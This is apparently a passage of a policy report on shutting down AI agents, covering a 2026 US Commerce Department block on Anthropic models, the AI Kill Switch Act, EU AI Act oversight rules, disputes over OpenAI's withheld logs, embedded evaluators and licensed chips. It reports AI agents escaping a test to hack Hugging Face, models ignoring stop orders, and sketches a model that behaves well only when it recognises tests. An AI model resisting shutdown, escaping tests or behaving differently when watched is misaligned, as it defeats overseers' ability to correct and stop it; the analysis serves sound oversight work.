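A pause costs a developer less in computing than one might expect. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing for a 100-day training run. Leaving the machines idle for two weeks wastes $14 million, or less if the company finds other work for them. If the finished model would earn $500 million a year, a two-week delay costs another $19 million in sales. Losing customers to a rival that did not pause could cost much more, but nobody can calculate that loss in advance.

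When an engineer orders a stop because of a false alert, colleagues can see exactly what the pause cost and who ordered it. It is harder to prove that a stop was worthwhile when the alert was real, because the harm it prevented never happened. The shop's night supervisor has the same problem on a smaller scale, so the shop should not blame anyone for a false alarm.

### The Commerce Department's block

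On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department relied on export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even when that person is in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reports. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

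Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, every American customer lost access on the same day too.

Reversing the order took much longer. After two weeks, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter did not mention Fable 5, the model whose safeguards had prompted the order (Fortune, 2026). The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

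The government also had a gentler procedure. Newsday reports that an executive order of 2 June let developers volunteer their most advanced models for a security review of up to a month before release. Outsiders cannot judge how well the procedure works because its framework is confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework.

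Anthropic called the block a possible "misunderstanding", according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). However, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

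Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such a process on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because it had nothing better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The sponsor's print, dated ten days before the introduction, contains these main provisions:

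| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Exemption | Companies that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use |
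| Required capabilities | Stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; court review if the company files within 60 days |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

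The bill would not cover the shop, because the shop does not sell a model. But an order to the developer under the bill could still stop the refund agent without warning.

The bill would require the department to consider, but not necessarily adopt, rules requiring a graded set of measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company could begin by throttling the system, which means slowing it, restricting its users or reducing its computing power. It could then disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would help businesses like the shop.

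Four kinds of incident could trigger an emergency order:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

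The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident.

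A petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If the department failed to answer it within five days, the petition would count as refused.

### Gaps in the bill

The bill probably would not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the Commerce Department's block, although Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both.

The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test, so the bill may not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and notes that one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others. The department could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents have left it. The bill supports that reading by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it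 doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could spend valuable days arguing the point.

The bill's trigger for an emergency order may not cover the Fable 5 case. The Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, and a report that somebody can get past a model's safeguards is not obviously an incident of any of the four kinds. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the sponsors' press release that the government could act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text such a risk activates the graded measures that companies may have to prepare, not an emergency order.

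The revenue test may also exclude the newest models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so if the $500 million must come from that model alone, the developer's most capable system is exempt until at least the following January. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

In other respects the triggers are very broad. The definition of loss of control includes a system changing a safety restriction without permission, and sets no minimum amount of harm. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models failed to comply with about 1% to 4% of stop orders. Not all such failures would count as interference, but if one in 100,000 agent sessions produced a covered incident, a developer with 10 million sessions a day would have 100 incidents to report each day. The Secretary would then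 nearly always have grounds for some kind of order.

The fines would hit smaller developers much harder than large ones. A developer that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a fine of $20 million a day is more than 14 times its daily income. For a developer that earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, the same fine is 18% of daily income. Such a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to shut down.

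The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also wants developers to have a kill switch, and that both men oppose slowing AI development in general.

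A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill some of the gaps. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before an incident occurred, and the power would also cover models that a company has not released.

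States can also require stop controls in the AI they buy, even if they have no power to shut a model down. MeriTalk reports that in September Oregon's governor ordered work on AI purchasing rules that may require a kill switch for certain systems.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties that closely match the safeguards for agents, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that decides who gets a loan would probably count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

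Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and organisations using the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. This is long enough for many customer complaints, but some legal disputes last longer.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (a "controlled stop" in the terms used for the server agent). Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These requirements fit the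 shop's night supervisor better than most company policies do, although the law sets no standard for how quickly the person must be able to act.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until the duties apply, installing a stop button on a high-risk agent is largely voluntary for European businesses, unless another law requires one.

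Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, The Next Web reports. Most agents run on such models, and this power was not postponed. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a measure. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the American bill's highest rate.

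The Commission's AI Office publishes nothing about such cases, so outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used the power. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, since OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was internal and never on the market. The European and American rules may therefore both fail to cover models that do harm before they reach the market.

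### Should a government be able to shut a model down?

A company deciding whether to stop its own system weighs what it would lose against harm that may fall on others. OpenAI's responders let a test continue on 27 June, and a different company suffered the break-in two weeks later. Competition makes this conflict of interest worse, as Anthropic's change of policy illustrates. A government can order a stop that the company would rather avoid, but an order to one developer leaves its rivals free to continue.

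Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured it. According to Lieu's office, the question was whether developers should have to maintain a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems. This is the less controversial half of the bill, and a voter could support it without wanting a cabinet secretary to control shutdowns.

The bill's shutdown power could be abused, because one department would decide that an incident had occurred, order the shutdown, hear the first appeal and impose the fine. A hostile administration could use it to punish a developer or to extract concessions in an unrelated dispute, and the company could spend up to a week offline before the department had to answer its petition. The report to Congress and the right to go to court would discourage such abuse, but both come after the shutdown.

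Officials may also make honest mistakes. They would depend heavily on the developer for information, and OpenAI itself needed nine days to connect its agents with the break-in. If a mistaken order took a model offline and 100,000 businesses each lost $1,000 a day, the damage would reach $100 million on the first day, which is the bill's threshold for a covered incident. Over the seven days that a company could spend petitioning the department, it would reach $700 million.

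These risks are a much better reason to narrow the power than to reject it. The US government stopped two models in June without a dedicated law, and it is likely to improvise again if something alarms officials. A statute can at least define the grounds for an order, require the mildest measure that would work, and give the company a deadline for a decision. The Kill Switch Act would be better if orders expired after a few days unless a judge extended them, and if the Act clearly covered agents that escape from a test. Orders based on risk alone could require a judge's approval from the start.

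Even a well-designed government power to order shutdowns would be too slow for most faults in agents. The Secretary would have to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and issue an order, while the shop's refund agent loses $3,000 a minute. The order also couldn't reach every copy of a model with published weights. A government shutdown order makes the most sense for a danger that lasts for days or weeks, such as a widely used model whose developer refuses to withdraw it.

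## What an outsider can verify

Suppose an insurer is considering whether to cover losses from the shop's refund agent. The shop assures the insurer that it can stop the agent, which could mean any of four things:

- A stop control exists.
- It is switched on everywhere the agent runs.
- It works in ordinary faults, such as a bad update.
- It would work against an agent that resists being stopped.

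Each claim is harder to establish than the one above it, and a company can truthfully make one while the next is false. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning before the Hugging Face break-in, but mainly in coding work, not in the research tests where the agents went wrong.

The table lists the evidence an outsider might get, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

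| Evidence | What it can support | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | A control exists | Almost nothing | It may be true but leave out what matters |
| Written policy | A control exists, and someone has the job of using it | Days of staff time | Staff may not follow it, and the company can change it |
| Witnessed demonstration | The control worked once, in an ordinary fault | Hours | The company may choose an easy case |
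| Audit with access to logs | The control was on wherever the logs reach, and worked in past faults | Weeks of specialists' time | The company may choose which logs to show |
| Evaluators inside the company | All of the above, with some evidence about resistance | Months, and access to trade secrets | The company may control access and publication |
| Continuous reporting to an authority | The control stays on and keeps working | Permanent staff on both sides | Nobody can report an incident they missed |
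| Checks built into hardware | Particular chips will stop, even if the software on them resists | New chips, and years of work | Other chips keep running |

### Statements, policies and demonstrations

A company that makes a false public statement risks legal trouble, so outsiders can give its statements some weight. Omission is a more common problem than false statements. In a letter to OpenAI about the break-in, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that reports published in August revealed a far larger attack than the company's first disclosures had suggested (Casar, 2026).

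A written policy gives an outsider a standard for checking the company's conduct. But to find out whether OpenAI's staff follow the 30-minute rule, for example, an outsider needs to know when each page went out and when each pause began. A policy can also change, as Anthropic's did when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

In a demonstration, the insurer could watch the shop halt the agent and check the receiving accounts for further refunds. The shop would probably pick a quiet morning and have its best engineer ready. It could also behave differently when watched. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during them. The insurer should therefore choose the agent, the time and the fault, and give little notice.

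Even a fair demonstration is weak evidence that every agent has the control switched on. If a company runs 40 agents and four of them lack a working stop, an insurer that tests five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. An agent missing from the company's list cannot be selected for testing.

### The logs that OpenAI withheld

An evaluation of an agent isn't credible unless a reviewer can examine the logs for problems that the score doesn't show. An agent may appear to obey a stop order because it had already finished its work when the order arrived, or appear to disobey because someone set up the test badly. It may do well in the test but badly with real customers, whose requests are less tidy. It may also pass despite having done something dangerous before it stopped, such as opening customer records it had no reason to read.

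On 10 August 2026, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their recent security incidents, including the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs. According to Casar, it instead referred to a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the outside investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. He answered that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

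Anthropic did not release its logs either. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company also did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. OpenAI did not answer a similar question, or one about reports that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. Outsiders need these answers to judge whether the controls were on everywhere, and the documents OpenAI offered do not provide them.

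There are good reasons not to publish such logs in full, since they may contain stolen passwords and working attack methods. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a strong argument against publishing raw logs, but a much weaker one against showing them in confidence to a congressional committee or a government agency.

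Casar's letter had no legal force, but others have more power to get records. A Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley demanded documents from OpenAI by 1 October, after Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, though that may take years.

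The outside investigators had access to logs from only a limited period. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had provided data on a single week, while Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both descriptions are fair, because nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. Blumenthal's letter also says that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators' findings could be accurate for everything they examined but still understate the scale of the incident.

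### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits after an incident sees what the company has kept and chosen to show. Evaluators who work inside the company can follow training, ask staff questions and look for unmonitored uses of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment.

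In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him with "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to keep its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access. OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

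| Company | Evaluator | Latest announced state | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with access since October | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consultancy | Early stage | Less access and narrower publication rights than METR |
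| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments planned | The first covers a single training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Agreement signed | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

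Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, since the model that did most of the hacking in July was internal. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. In its reply to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

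Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, even for a pilot, because OpenAI had promised employee-like access and its own evaluator says it did not get that access.

The better agreements let evaluators disclose the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. At Anthropic, METR can publicly question a redaction, and the company cannot veto METR's findings. This is an improvement on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve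 METR's post about the test, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time.

Money can compromise evaluators too. Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI as payment, and METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic is paying Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it hopes to be invited back.

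If each member of Apollo's team costs $25,000 a month, six people for four months cost $600,000. A large AI developer can easily afford that, but the shop cannot. A developer's bigger concern is that trade secrets could leak.

The work announced at OpenAI concentrates on how models behave and whether monitors would notice, rather than on how quickly the company can shut down its agents, even though a full shutdown took ten days in July. The evaluators could ask for an unannounced shutdown drill and time it. This would take a few hours of their four months, and the public would learn more about the company's ability to stop its agents than from another review of test scores.

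### Missing standards and auditors

When an accountant signs a company's books, readers know roughly what the accountant checked and who can punish the accountant for dishonesty. AI has no equivalent that buyers can generally rely on. The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. A summary by the project's co-publisher, Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, says that businesses struggle to show that their systems are reliable and that governments lack consistent ways to oversee them.

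The second part of the project recommends that assurers form professional associations to set out what a competent assurer must know, vet applicants and publish lists of members. The Partnership on AI also wants these associations to investigate complaints and expel members who break the rules. Until such bodies exist, the shop's insurer has little way to tell whether an auditor does careful work.

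Few companies seem eager to pay for an audit. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value, and that assurers often cannot access the systems and documents they need. For example, if an audit costs $20,000 and lowers the shop's insurance premium by $5,000, the shop will not buy one. That would change quickly if an insurer refused to cover unaudited agents or a law required audits.

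Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers compare evaluators' access, but a standard for working conditions does not define an adequate stop control.

### Continuous reporting to an authority

An audit goes out of date when the company changes its model or tools, but regular reports to an authority can show whether a control stays on. US securities rules already require brokers to report their orders in listed shares and options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. An AI developer could similarly report how many agents it is running, what share of them a stop control covers, the result of each drill, and every incident.

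The United States has no such system for AI agents. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* notes that federal review of new models is voluntary. OpenAI now favours compulsory incident reports and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, and the AI Kill Switch Act would add government audits.

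An authority that judges companies by how many incidents they report can penalize the wrong one. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and notices 90% of them, so it reports 18, while another has 50 but notices only 20%, so it reports 10. The authority therefore needs some way to check what share of incidents each company misses, such as planting harmless test incidents and counting how many appear in the reports.

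Employees are a useful check on those reports because they may know about incidents the company left out. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter in which twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight exists.

### Chips that run only with a licence

All the evidence so far depends on people inside the company or on software the company controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building a check into the hardware. Each AI chip would contain a secure module holding a digital licence with an expiry date. The module would confirm that the licence is genuine by checking a signature that only the issuer can produce. If the issuer declined to renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop working.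 The think tank's main concern was national security, including chips smuggled to countries under export controls, but a regulator could also use the mechanism to stop a dangerous system.

In principle, this has an advantage over the other evidence because a model that resists shutdown can ignore a message and might interfere with ordinary software, but it cannot forge a sound digital signature. An inspector could also test sample chips by letting their licences lapse.

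Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's H100 chip can prove to a remote computer which firmware (built-in software) it is running, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. These products show that a chip can check its own state and enforce a licence, but not that the check would survive a determined attack by the chip's owner. The think tank itself called for more security research before anyone relied on it for that purpose. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit it.

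Tampering is a serious objection, because the owner has the chip and can spend years attacking it. Regular inspections would help but would be expensive across millions of chips. Older chips without the module would keep working for years, and other countries could make chips that never have it. An agent built on a small model may not need a specialised chip.

The licence issuer would also gain enormous power. A government could switch off the data centres of a rival country or a company it disliked, and anyone who stole the signing key could undermine the whole scheme. Splitting the power among several issuers, so that none could block a renewal alone, would reduce the risk of abuse but slow an emergency stop.

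Licensing is also slow. If licences last a week, a refusal to renew takes effect after three and a half days on average and a week at most. The faulty refund agent could lose about $30 million in a full week. Hour-long licences would work faster, but a one-hour failure at the issuer could stop every chip. Licensed chips might be worth having as a last resort against a very dangerous system, but they can't replace an ordinary business's stop controls.

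### Can anyone prove that a stop works against resistance?

Testing cannot prove that a stop would work against an agent that resists it. The confidence calculation for the shop's drills assumes that a real emergency resembles the tests. A faulty valve does not behave differently because it is being tested, but a resisting agent might cooperate whenever it suspects a test and resist only when it has a good chance of success.

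Suppose a model would resist 10% of real stop orders but recognises 99% of tests and always complies in those. It would resist in 0.1% of tests and have a 74% chance of passing 300 in a row. The usual calculation would then put its failure rate below 1%, although the true rate is 10%.

A tester can avoid this problem by asking people, or another model, to try to defeat the control with full knowledge of how it works. If they succeed, the control has a weakness, whether or not the agent would try to exploit it. METR reports that three-week tests of this kind found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and a number in OpenAI's in October. If the attackers fail, they have shown only that they could not defeat the control in the time they had, and a more capable model might still do so.

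Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that before a developer continues, it should be able to claim with confidence that training did not reward subverting the developer's controls, that strong tests found no tendency to subvert them, that no model tried to do so in internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. Together these claims are better evidence than any one test. But the claim about internal use requires nearly complete logs, and the claim about detection becomes harder to support as models reason less in readable language.

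Outsiders usually have to decide whether to grant an agent particular permissions, which doesn't always require proof that it is safe in every situation. Suppose wider permissions would let the shop's agent save $100,000 a year, but an agent that defeated its stop could cause a $10 million loss. The permissions are worth granting only if the chance of that loss is below 1% a year, and no test available today could establish that. But if the bank enforces its own limit, which caps the shop's losses at $50,000 a year, the shop comes out ahead even if the stop fails.

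Partial evidence can guide decisions if less harm is permitted where the evidence is weak. The insurer could cover ordinary faults after a surprise drill and a review of the logs, and cap its cover for an agent that resists intervention at the amount the bank's own limit allows.
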